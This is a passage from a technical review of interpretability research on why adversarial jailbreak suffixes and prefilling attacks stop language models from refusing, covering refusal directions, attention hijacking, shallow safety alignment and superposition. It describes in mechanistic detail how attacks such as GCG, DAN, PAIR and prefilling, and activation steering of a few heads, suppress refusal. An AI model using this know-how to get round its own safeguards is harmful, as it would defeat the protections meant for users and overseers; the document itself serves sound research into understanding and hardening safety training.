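where $e$ is the token's embedding, $a_k$ the output of attention head $k$, and $m_\ell$ the output of the MLP in layer $\ell$. The researchers picked the eight heads that contributed most on harmful requests. With the adversarial suffix, these heads added much less along the refusal direction than they did with no suffix or a random one, and their attention moved from the request to the suffix. In this case, then, the model seems not to have built up the refusal signal in the first place. That is more informative than the low reading at the end, because it identifies some of the components responsible.

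The group stressed that they had studied only one model and one suffix, and that their analysis did not fully explain how suffixes work. They also did not run the most direct test, which would be to restore the refusal direction with the suffix still in place and see whether the model refuses again.

Suffixes seem to do more than reduce activation along the refusal direction. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) studied thousands of suffixes and found that those that transferred tended to move activations both against the refusal direction and at right angles to it. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to the missing test with LOCA, a method that finds the smallest set of internal changes that makes the model refuse an individual jailbreak again. Applying LOCA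 to many unreadable suffixes could show how often restoring the refusal direction would be enough.

### Harmfulness or refusal?

An earlier result seems to contradict the Qwen experiment. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) looked for a representation of harmfulness in the chat model Vicuna and found that adversarial suffixes changed it little. According to *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), Vicuna could still accurately separate harmful from harmless instructions under effective jailbreaks, though the analysis covered only two types. If the refusal direction measures harmfulness, it is hard to see why a suffix would barely change that measurement in Vicuna but reduce it to a harmless level in Qwen.

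Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, offer a way to reconcile the two findings. They argue that a model represents whether a request is harmful separately from whether it will refuse, and that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal without reversing the harmfulness signal.

Zhao and colleagues compared activations in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat template tokens. At each position, they formed one cluster from harmful requests that the model refused and another from harmless requests that it accepted. Harmful requests that the model wrongly accepted lay closer to the cluster of refused harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but closer to the cluster of accepted harmless requests at the end of the prompt. Harmless requests that the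 model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. So the activations seem to reflect harmfulness at the earlier position and whether the model will refuse at the later one.

Clusters can mislead. The model might have accepted a request because it had misjudged it as harmless by the end of the template. Zhao and colleagues therefore computed a separate harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and compared its effects with those of the refusal direction. Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so they needed a task in which the two would have different effects. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. The next table shows the pattern of answers in their examples.

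| Request in the question | No change | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| A harmful request | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The cake example is weak evidence about the refusal direction, because the model answered "No" even without it. The harmful request is stronger evidence, because adding the direction made the model answer that the request could *not* cause harm. If the direction represented harmfulness, adding it should have strengthened the "Certainly". Instead, it apparently makes words of refusal more likely, even where "No" means "this is safe".

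In the comments on a forum version of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader questioned the name "refusal direction", because answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. The researchers replied that the name mainly describes the direction's function, and that the direction may work shallowly, by triggering refusal words directly. If so, a suffix that suppresses the direction may change little more than how the reply begins. The rest of the reply would follow from its opening, as Cherepanova and Zou suggested for their gibberish prompts.

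*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) studies a different problem, but it supports the split between compliance and perceived harmfulness. It tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. When the researchers gave a model a classification task and subtracted a direction for compliance, it replied that it could not assist. When they instead subtracted a direction for perceived harmfulness, it did the task and called the content safe.

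The split between harmfulness and refusal fits the Qwen experiment, which took its reading at the last token, where Zhao and colleagues find refusal. It is also consistent with Zou and colleagues' finding that the harmfulness reading survives. But the evidence that suffixes in particular leave harmfulness intact is weaker. Across jailbreak types, Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal reading fell overall, while the harmfulness reading stayed high for only some of them. If the harmfulness reading is taken at the end of the original request, a suffix placed after that point can't change it, so only a reading taken after the suffix can test whether harmfulness survives.

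*Understanding Jailbreak Success* examined a wider range of jailbreaks than Zou and colleagues had, and found that the effective ones did noticeably reduce the model's perception of harm. Ball's later update, *Jailbreak steering generalization*, reported that GCG suffixes optimized separately for each prompt looked consistent with the other effective jailbreaks. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that adversarial phrasing appeared to affect harm-related features more in Gemma than in Llama. But GCG didn't work on either model, so the study's suffixes contained readable framing words and tell us little about gibberish.

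In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both readings for three kinds of readable attack on Llama-3.1-8B, using only prompts that had succeeded.

| Attack | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| DAN (asks the model to play a persona) | High | Low |
| PAIR (rewords the request) | Low | High |
| CodeAttack (hides the request in code) | Low | Low |

The PAIR row is hard to reconcile with any theory in which jailbreaks must suppress the refusal direction, because these prompts strengthened it and the model answered anyway. Chua and colleagues left out GCG because the 2024 group had already analysed it, so their comparison doesn't show which row an unreadable suffix would resemble. The Qwen experiment rules out the PAIR pattern for the one suffix it tested but doesn't distinguish between the other two patterns.

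Chua and colleagues also found that in Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions were closely aligned in the middle layers and almost perpendicular in the late ones. If researchers take their refusal direction from a layer where the two nearly coincide and see a drop along it, they can't tell whether the suffix lowered harmfulness or refusal. Some of the disagreement between studies may come from this ambiguity rather than from differences between jailbreaks.

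### Is one direction enough?

The causal tests show that one direction can control refusal, but other directions might control it too. Wollschläger and colleagues used gradients to search for them in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They looked for directions that increased refusal when added and stopped it when removed, while barely changing replies to harmless requests.

They found whole regions of such vectors, which they call concept cones. A cone with $N$ dimensions contains every direction that one can make by combining $N$ perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ in non-negative amounts:

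$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}.$$

In two dimensions, the cone is the quarter of the plane between two perpendicular arrows. To test a cone, Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 directions from it and removed each in turn. They found cones of up to five dimensions that controlled refusal in every model they tested. The weakest directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, especially in smaller models.

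A single refusal mechanism can produce a two-dimensional cone, so a cone alone doesn't show that a model has several mechanisms. Suppose only the horizontal direction $(1, 0)$ matters, and take the perpendicular vectors $b_1 = (0.71, 0.71)$ and $b_2 = (0.71, -0.71)$. Removing either one from the activations $(8, 0)$ leaves about $(4, \pm 4)$, which halves the horizontal component. If half is too little to trigger refusal, then removing either vector stops refusal, as does removing any vector between them, and together these vectors form a two-dimensional cone.

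A refusal direction perpendicular to the original one isn't necessarily independent of it. If two directions $r$ and $v$ satisfy $r^\top v = 0$, removing $v$ from the activations at one layer leaves their projection on $r$ unchanged. But later layers can turn a change along one direction into a change along the other. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, and in their models, removing either one reduced the activation along the other in later layers.

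They therefore set a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ meet it if removing one never changes how strongly the activations express the other, at any layer $l$:

$$\cos\!\big(x^{(l)}, \lambda\big) = \cos\!\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{without } \mu}, \lambda\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\!\big(x^{(l)}, \mu\big) = \cos\!\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{without } \lambda}, \mu\big).$$

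In practice the search made the differences small but could not eliminate them. It still found several directions that came close to this standard and affected refusal much more than random vectors did, though each new one was weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together had a larger effect than removing one. This is the best evidence that refusal has more than one part. The researchers acknowledge a limitation: they optimized all the directions towards the same sample replies, so some could be different ways of producing the same opening words.

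Wollschläger and colleagues produced suffixes that strongly reduced activation along one of these extra, independent directions, and some of the suffixes worked as jailbreaks. A suffix might therefore succeed while activation along the original refusal direction stays fairly high, and measuring only that direction would miss the cause.

### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed refusal directions for 11 categories, including hate speech, questions too incomplete to answer, tasks beyond the model's abilities, and harmless requests refused by mistake. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were close to perpendicular. Safety refusals were more similar to one another than to refusals due to missing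 information or limited ability.

Despite these differences, adding almost any of the directions had much the same effect. Joad and colleagues used a test set on which each unaltered model refused exactly half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. In Gemma, every direction raised both refusal rates above 90%. The researchers compare this shared effect to a single control knob. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the replies. One direction produced replies about not being human, another brief expressions of confusion, and others warnings about safety or the law.

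The comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because differences are hard to see when a model refuses nearly everything. At lower strengths the curves were also similar, although the non-safety directions raised refusal somewhat more slowly. One exception was the direction for incomplete questions in Qwen-7B, which had practically no effect, leaving refusal at 50% for harmful requests and 47% for harmless ones.

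Removing the directions revealed larger differences. The table gives the percentage of previously refused requests that each model no longer refused, across all categories.

| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Crime | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Incomplete questions | 1.3% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| Mistaken refusals | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
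| Mixture of all 11 categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Joad and colleagues take the last row as evidence of a shared core, and simple geometry shows why a mixture might isolate one. Suppose that each direction is the sum of a shared part and a part of its own, both equally long, and that all the separate parts are perpendicular to one another and to the shared part. Any two directions then have a cosine of 0.5, as most of the measured ones roughly do. Each has a cosine of 0.71 with the shared part. In the average of 11 directions, the shared part keeps its full length while the separate parts largely cancel, and the cosine with the shared part rises to

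$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{1 + 1/11}} \approx 0.96.$$

The mixed direction is therefore almost entirely the common component. The direction the 2024 group found may be at least partly the same, since averaging over a varied set of harmful requests also averages over many kinds of refusal.

However, not all of the paper's results agree. Joad and colleagues report that removing the safety direction brought refusal close to zero in the safety categories but left 30% to 50% of it in several others. Six of the 11 categories concern safety or content policy, so one would expect the general safety row to be far higher than 1.8% to 14.1%. The composition of the two test sets may explain part of the gap. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the evidence that the mixture works is stronger than the evidence that any particular single direction fails.

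To see what the directions had in common, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation vector into a small number of active features from a much larger learned list. They found a core of features that many kinds of refusal shared and a longer list that appeared in only one or a few. Directions rebuilt from the refusal features had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.97 with the originals. A single direction is therefore compatible with many mechanisms, because it can summarize several features that normally rise and fall together. A suffix might lower all of these features or only some, and the activation's component along the single direction would fall either way.

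### A persona that stops refusal

Refusal may also depend on something outside all these refusal directions. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) computed a direction for a compliant persona by comparing activations under two sets of system prompts, one telling the model to be compliant and the other telling it the opposite. They then added this direction while Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B processed 313 harmful requests. In Llama, the refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, but 56.2% of the replies were incoherent or otherwise degenerate, so most refusals did not become useful answers.

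To test whether the persona direction was responsible, Zhong and Li removed it again at various layers.

| Change to the model | Llama: refused | Qwen: refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona added | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Persona added, then removed at the same layer | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Persona added, then removed two layers later | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Persona added, then removed four layers later | 49.8% | 38.3% |
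| Persona added, random direction removed two layers later | 1.6% | 32.3% |
| Persona added, refusal direction also added at an early layer | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Persona added, refusal direction also added at a late layer | 42.8% | 69.6% |

Zhong and Li emphasize the recovery to 96.8%, but removing a vector at the layer where they had just added it mostly undoes the intervention, so the results from later layers are more informative. Two layers after the addition, removing the persona direction still restored most refusals, while removing a random direction had no effect. After four layers, the recovery was much weaker, presumably because the intervening layers had already acted on the persona.

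The researchers conclude that the model still computes refusal but the persona stops the model from expressing it. They infer that the persona vector doesn't simply cancel the refusal signal, because the persona and refusal directions are far from opposite, with cosines of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. But even with a small negative cosine, the added vector could cancel the signal if it is long enough. In the two-dimensional example above, the harmful and harmless averages were 5 units apart along the refusal direction. A persona vector with a cosine of −0.18 and a length of 28 would close that gap.

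The early-layer result is also hard to interpret. Adding the refusal direction in early layers did not restore refusal, which Zhong and Li take as a sign that the persona acts in later layers. Llama refused only 2.6% of the requests in this condition, but its replies contained almost no harmful information. Adding the direction early seems to have disrupted the model in some other way, as the researchers suspect. Measuring the refusal direction at each layer, with and without the persona, would test their account more directly.

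Zhong and Li did not test suffixes, but their results suggest that a suffix could also work by pushing a model towards a compliant persona without interfering with how it computes refusal. The suffix in the Qwen 1.8B experiment doesn't fit this explanation well, because the heads that normally write the refusal signal contributed less of it. Other suffixes might, and a weak refusal signal at the last token would not be enough to distinguish a persona shift from interference with the refusal computation.

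## How does a suffix change what the model attends to?

When the 2024 group added an adversarial suffix to harmful requests for Qwen 1.8B, the heads that normally write the refusal signal shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. That result came from one suffix on one small model. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif studied 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma2-2B, a chat model with about two billion parameters, and checked their findings on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. They wanted to know which route a suffix's influence takes through the network and how much of the information reaching the end of the prompt comes from the suffix.

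### Cutting one route

In a prompt with a suffix, the order is always the request, the suffix, the chat template tokens, and then the reply. The suffix can't change the vectors at the request's tokens because they come before it. It can influence the reply in two ways. It can change the vectors at the template tokens, and the model predicts the first token of the reply from the last of these. The reply's tokens can also attend to the suffix directly.

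Attention knockout tests a route by removing it. Each head first computes a raw score $s_{ij}$ for how much position $i$ should attend to position $j$, and softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

Researchers stop the template tokens from attending to the suffix by setting $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity wherever $i$ is a template token and $j$ a suffix token. Those attention weights become zero, and the others scale up so that the total is still 1. Suppose a head at the last template token gives the request a weight of 0.3, the suffix 0.5 and the template 0.2. After the knockout, the request has 0.6 and the template 0.4. The suffix is still in the prompt, and the reply can still attend to it.

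With this route cut, Gemma2-2B almost always went back to refusing.

Part of that result follows from the transformer's design. If the cut covers every layer, nothing from the suffix reaches the template tokens, and their vectors are nearly the same as they would be for the bare request, apart from small differences that their later position in the text can cause. The model must then start its reply much as it would without the suffix, with a refusal. The design doesn't guarantee that the refusal will last, because every later token of the reply can attend to the suffix directly, but this direct attention was evidently too weak to reverse the refusal.

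Ben-Tov and colleagues also ran a harder version of the test, in which they started the reply themselves with an affirmative phrase. Although the knockout couldn't change this opening, the model usually went on to refuse. A suffix's effect on the template tokens therefore matters beyond the first few words of the reply.

### Copying activations from one run to another

Knockout shows that a route is necessary. To test whether it is also sufficient, researchers use activation patching, in which they record activations in one run of the model and insert them at the same positions in another. Ben-Tov and colleagues took the activations at the template tokens from successful jailbreaks and inserted them into runs that would otherwise have ended in refusal. In most cases, this was enough to make the jailbreak work.

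A few template tokens can carry the effect of a whole suffix because the model can still get the content of its reply from the intact request. The template tokens only have to make the model start complying and keep it from reversing course, and each further word makes it more likely to continue. Where patching failed, the model may also have needed direct access to the suffix while writing the reply.

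Patching a model's activations can change its behavior for reasons unrelated to the information patched in. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) studied prefilling, a simpler attack in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. Kwon replaced the activations at the start of the reply with their average over harmful requests, and the model refused in 100% of cases. It also refused in 100% of cases when Kwon used the average over harmless requests. The patch had merely disrupted the reply, and the disrupted model defaulted to refusing.

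The same doubt applies when a knockout restores refusal, because damage can easily make a chat model refuse. It applies less to the patching experiment on suffixes, which runs in the opposite direction, because damage is unlikely to make the model answer the request coherently.

### The dominance score

To measure how much a suffix contributes, one could add up the attention weights on its tokens. Weights can mislead, though, because a head may attend strongly to a token and copy almost nothing from it. Ben-Tov and colleagues instead used a dominance score, which takes into account both the weight and the vector that the head copies. Let $Y_i$ be the combined output of a layer's attention heads at position $i$. Each head adds up contributions from all the positions it attends to, so $Y_i$ splits into one vector for each part of the prompt. If $Y_{T \to i}$ is the vector from part $T$, the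 dominance of that part is

$$D_T = \frac{Y_{T \to i} \cdot Y_i}{\|Y_i\|^2}.$$

Take a layer whose output has two dimensions. The request contributes $(1, 0)$, the suffix $(3, 1)$ and the template $(0, 1)$, for a total of $(4, 2)$ with a squared length of 20. The shares are

$$D_{\text{request}} = \tfrac{4}{20} = 0.2, \qquad D_{\text{suffix}} = \tfrac{14}{20} = 0.7, \qquad D_{\text{template}} = \tfrac{2}{20} = 0.1.$$

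The shares of all parts of the prompt always add up to 1, so the suffix's share can grow only if another part's share shrinks. A share can also be negative, if that part of the prompt contributes in the opposite direction to the total.

GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much to the template tokens as other kinds of appended text did, while the request's share fell. The paper's term "hijackers" comes from this crowding-out. *Attention Slipping* (2025) reports a similar effect in several models. Attention moved gradually away from the unsafe request as an attack developed, both with suffixes and with readable jailbreaks such as role-play.

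### Do dominant suffixes work on more requests?

Some suffixes work on only a few requests, while others work on many. Ben-Tov and colleagues call a suffix more universal if it works on more requests, and they found that more universal suffixes tended to be more dominant. At layer 20 of Gemma2-2B, the Spearman correlation between universality and dominance was 0.55. A correlation of 1 would mean that the suffixes have the same order in both rankings, and 0 would mean that the rankings are unrelated.

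A correlation of 0.55 is moderate. Its square is about 0.30, so dominance accounts for about 30% of the variation in the suffixes' universality ranks. If both quantities follow a bell curve, the more dominant of two randomly chosen suffixes would work on more requests about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Dominance probably helps the attack work, since damping the suffix's strongest contributions at least halved the attack's success. But most of the variation in universality has some other source. One possibility is what the suffix writes, because the score measures only how much it writes, and two suffixes with the same score can write entirely different things. Suppose that in the example above, the first dimension makes the model talk about weather and the second about music. If we swap the two numbers in every vector, the request contributes $(0, 1)$, the suffix $(1, 3)$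 and the template $(1, 0)$. The shares are still 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, but the suffix now pushes mainly towards music instead of weather.

The score may also be less informative about optimized text in other places. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) found that when this text comes before the request, attention in most layers stays mainly on the request even though the attack succeeds. They averaged the attention weights of the reply's tokens, so their result doesn't contradict the measurements at the template tokens. Unlike a suffix, text placed before the request can change the vectors at the request's own tokens, so it may have less need to draw attention away from them.

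### What does a suffix write?

Two later papers measure how far a suffix's contribution points along the refusal direction. The first, *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, finds that suffix tokens tend to become attention sinks, which are tokens that receive far more attention than their content seems to warrant. Start-of-text markers, punctuation and chat template tokens are often sinks too. The suffix sinks change the residual stream along the refusal direction, so the refusal signal weakens layer by layer. Reducing the sinks' influence lowered attack success by up to 84%, and increasing their influence raised it. This connects the attention results to the drop along the refusal direction in the Qwen 1.8B experiment, at least in the cases where attack success fell the most.

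Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, traced the same direction back to single tokens in Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B. For each head, they worked out which direction in its output feeds the refusal direction in the middle layers. Call this $r_h$. The contribution of token $k$ at the end of the prompt is then

$$z_k = a_{ik} \cdot \frac{v_k \cdot r_h - \mu}{\sigma},$$

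where $v_k$ is the vector that the head takes from token $k$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the projection $v_k \cdot r_h$ on harmless prompts. Unlike dominance, this number has a meaningful sign. A negative value means that the token pushes the head against refusal.

The researchers sorted the heads that reacted to attacks into two groups. About 20 heads in each model, most of them in the first four layers, wrote less of the refusal signal during a successful attack than for the plain request. Another 17 heads in Llama-3-8B and 19 in Llama-2-7B, mainly in layers 5 to 12, wrote more. In both groups, the change came from the tokens the attack added, with median contributions of about −1.5 standard deviations in the first group and +1.5 in the second. The request's own tokens contributed close to zero.

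The researchers sorted the heads by whether their reading fell or rose, so some such split was bound to appear. The more informative result is that the fall came from the added tokens. These tokens pushed the readings below the level of a harmless prompt, whereas only drawing attention away from the request would have returned them to that level. So attacks seem to both draw attention away from the request and contribute content of their own.

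Yin and colleagues then imitated the attack on plain harmful requests by pushing the heads in the first group against the refusal direction. Doing this to eight heads made Llama-3-8B comply 95.0% of the time and Llama-2-7B 81.6%. With about 20 random heads, the compliance rates were 4.0% and 10.2%. Subtracting a refusal direction was already known to stop refusal. The new finding is that doing so at a few heads near the start of the network is enough. The researchers note that real attacks may also work in other ways.

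They also argue that the second group of heads preserves a signal of harmfulness while the attack succeeds. The signal survives but is much weaker. In Llama-2-7B, the average size of the middle-layer activations along the refusal direction fell 44%, from 0.397 for plain harmful requests to 0.222 under attack. In Llama-3-8B, it fell 28%. Switching off the second group under attack lowered the averages by a further 18% in Llama-2-7B and 14% in Llama-3-8B, so other components must account for much of the remaining signal.

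This study tested gibberish suffixes alongside several other attacks, including readable ones such as reworded requests, so its averages may hide differences between kinds of attack, as Chua and colleagues' comparison of three readable attacks suggests. The researchers also kept only requests that the model refused when plain and answered when attacked, which left 378 pairs for Llama-2-7B and 176 for Llama-3-8B out of roughly 10,000 attempts.

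### Why a few positions matter so much

*Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (2025) proposes that safety training causes models to rely so heavily on the template tokens. Because the same tokens stand between every request and every reply, the paper argues, the model learns to base its decision to refuse on the information it has gathered there. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) provides evidence consistent with this. When the researchers inserted the template tokens that normally open a reply into the middle of one, the activations at those tokens revealed whether the text was harmful far more clearly than the activations at the reply's own tokens. The effect appeared in models from several developers, including Llama, Gemma and gpt-oss.

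The other half of the explanation concerns the reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with the base models from which developers had made them. They gave both versions the same harmful answers and measured, at each token $k$, how differently the two predicted what comes next:

$$d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big),$$

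where $x$ is the request and $y_{<k}$ the answer up to that point. In both Llama and Gemma, the difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after them. Once an answer was under way, the chat model continued it almost as the base model would have. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

To show how little a model needs to look safe, they started the replies of base models, which had no safety training, with the opening words of a refusal. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that led to a harmful reply.

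| Opening supplied to the base model | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The base models had learned from ordinary writing that a text that opens with an apology usually goes on to decline. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by making that opening more likely, and the usual methods do little more than that. People who write example replies don't begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. When training rewards or penalises the model's own replies, nearly all its replies to harmful requests soon start with a refusal, so the model is hardly ever penalised for what it would write after a different start.

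The same shortcut works in reverse. As Qi and colleagues supplied more tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful replies from the chat models rose from near zero to over 50%. Suffix searches usually exploit this too, because they optimize only for an agreeable opening and let the model continue from there. A suffix that dominates the template tokens controls the vector from which the model computes that opening.

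However, shallow training can't fully explain this. When the suffix was blocked from influencing the template tokens, Gemma2-2B usually went back to refusing, even after an affirmative start. If only the opening mattered, it should have complied either way.

### Does the opening keep its hold?

Kwon's experiments suggest the opposite. A knockout with an affirmative start resembles an ordinary prefilling attack, because it leaves the template tokens almost as they would be without a suffix. Gemma2-2B usually refused under that knockout, but in Qwen2.5-1.5B, prefilling alone cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. The difference may be due to the models or the openings. How much the template tokens matter after the first few words seems to vary from case to case.

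Kwon also used knockout to study how the opening continues to influence the reply, this time cutting attention from the reply's later tokens to the opening. As a control, Kwon removed the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt, to guard against the kind of disruption that had made the patching result unreliable.

| Attention removed (Qwen2.5-1.5B) | Refused | Contained harmful instructions |
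|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 51% |
| From the early part of the reply to the opening | 24% | 18% |
| From the late part of the reply to the opening | 4% | 53% |
| From the whole reply to the opening | 29% | 3% |
| From the early part to elsewhere, same amount | 1% | 50% |

The early part of the reply clearly depends on the opening, and Phi-3-mini, a model from another developer, gave much the same result. Yet refusal returned in only about a quarter of cases. When the whole reply was cut off from the opening, almost no harmful instructions remained, but in 68% of replies the model lost track of its answer and produced text that was neither harmful nor a refusal.

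This is clearer in a base model, which has no trained refusal to suppress. In the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the early knockout reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. A seven-billion-parameter version behaved similarly. Kwon concludes that the opening works mainly because language models tend to continue what they have begun. Safety training had a smaller effect. When the knockout made the compliant continuation less likely, the chat model shifted about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal words as the base model did.

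What happens with a prefilled opening doesn't necessarily happen with a suffix, because a prefill leaves the prompt untouched, whereas a suffix changes how the model processes the template tokens before the reply starts. But the prefill result suggests that a suffix works partly by interfering with the model's decision at those tokens, and that the model's tendency to continue a reply it has begun accounts for much of the remaining effect.

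Shallowness comes from training, and developers can reduce it. Qi and colleagues trained models on examples that begin with a harmful answer and then turn to a refusal. This spread the difference from the base model deeper into the reply and often made attacks less successful. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that trains in stages and measures how strongly training suppresses unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 of a reply. Averaged over three models, the method raised that measure from 3.3 to 9.0, and the models resisted prefilling better. If the template tokens are so useful to an attacker because training is shallow, a suffix that dominates them should help the attacker less in such a model. Running the suffix knockout on models trained both ways would test this.

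## Why can unrelated patterns activate or suppress a meaningful feature?

An adversarial suffix can weaken a model's refusal signal even though its tokens have nothing to do with refusing. One possible reason is superposition. A network that stores more features than it has dimensions has to let their directions overlap, so activating one feature slightly changes the readings of others. An attacker could then control a meaningful feature through many unrelated ones, using an input that looks like noise.

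### More features than dimensions

A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions. The residual stream of Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions, but the model scores more than 128,000 tokens, each with its own direction in the output matrix. Most of these directions must overlap with others, though the overlaps can be small. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, either positive or negative.

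Suppose that an activation vector is a sum of features, $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$, where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ is its direction, with length 1. Projecting $h$ onto $v_j$ to read feature $j$ gives

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

The first term is the feature's true strength. The sum is interference from the other active features, and it disappears only if all of them are perpendicular to $v_j$.

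On ordinary inputs, few features are active at once and their effects on an unrelated feature partly cancel. Suppose five features are active at a full strength of 1, and each has a cosine of 0.05 with the target feature, with a random sign. Their combined interference is typically about $\sqrt{5} \times 0.05 \approx 0.11$ and can't exceed 0.25. A network can filter out this interference by subtracting 0.3 from each feature's reading and setting negative results to zero.

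Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, describe this safeguard and explain how an attacker can defeat it. Suppose the attacker activates 100 unrelated features at a strength of only 0.2, choosing ones that all have a cosine of +0.05 to the target. The interference is

$$100 \times 0.2 \times 0.05 = 1.0,$$

so the target appears fully active although it is absent. If the 100 features are perpendicular to one another, each gives a reading of 0.2, which is below the threshold. The network then ignores every feature that is present and responds to one that isn't. The attack doesn't even need a larger activation vector. The 100 weak features add up to a vector of length 2, compared with about 2.2 for five strong ones.

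Features with a cosine of −0.05 would instead contribute −1.0, enough to cancel a fully active target. Interference could therefore suppress a refusal signal as easily as it could create a false reading of "weather".

The example understates the attacker's difficulty. With cosines of 0.016, as in Llama 3 8B, the attacker would need 320 features for the same effect. The attacker also chooses pixels or tokens, not activations, so there may be no input that produces the right combination. But a real network has many layers, and interference in one layer can feed into the next.

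### Changing the amount of superposition

To test whether superposition makes networks vulnerable, Gorton and Lewis used a toy model that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022. The model is trained to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Because the features are known in advance, researchers can calculate exactly how many the network stores per dimension.

Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by training 30 networks on data that varied in how often features were present, from 100% of the time down to 10%. When every feature is always present, storing more than 20 of them causes constant interference, so the network gains little from it. Rare features seldom occur together, so the network stores more of them. Gorton and Lewis then searched for small input changes that would spoil the reconstruction. Networks that stored more features per dimension were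 more vulnerable, with a correlation of about 0.99 for one type of attack.

The one exception was that vulnerability dropped when the features formed pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Gorton and Lewis don't explain this, but each feature in such a pair overlaps with only one other, so an attacker can't add up many small overlaps.

Changing how often features appear also changes the inputs under attack, which complicates the comparison. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have hidden the effect rather than produced it. They also tested the reverse by training new networks on the same kinds of data with adversarial inputs mixed in. These networks stored fewer features per dimension. In one pair they compared in detail, the robust network had half as much average interference between features as the ordinary one.

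The second test shows that training for robustness reduces superposition. It doesn't show that the reduction makes the network robust, since adversarial training could change other things too. In fact, the robust networks often resisted attacks better than their amount of superposition would predict. The researchers suspect that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

Real networks are harder to study because nobody knows all of their features. Gorton and Lewis examined ResNet18, an image classifier, in one ordinary version and three adversarially trained ones. They trained sparse autoencoders to reconstruct each version's activations. The reconstruction errors should be larger when more features share the same space. For a fixed number of active features, the errors were smaller in the more robust versions.

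This has at least one other explanation, although Gorton and Lewis could think of none. Adversarial training discourages a network from using fragile patterns, so its activations may contain less detail. That would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not the remaining features overlapped.

Adversarial pictures also activated more of the learned features than clean ones did. In the last group of layers, a strong attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351. The interference account predicts this increase, but an autoencoder trained on ordinary pictures may need more features to describe any unusual activation vector. The researchers could not directly change the amount of superposition in ResNet18, so the causal evidence that superposition creates vulnerability comes only from the toy networks.

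### Predicting an attack from the geometry

If interference makes an attack work, the overlaps between features should determine what the attack looks like. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues derived this prediction for a small artificial task in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026). Each input is a list of numbers that give evidence for different classes, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. Researchers can therefore calculate whether an altered input still belongs to its original class, whereas with photographs they have to rely on human judgement.

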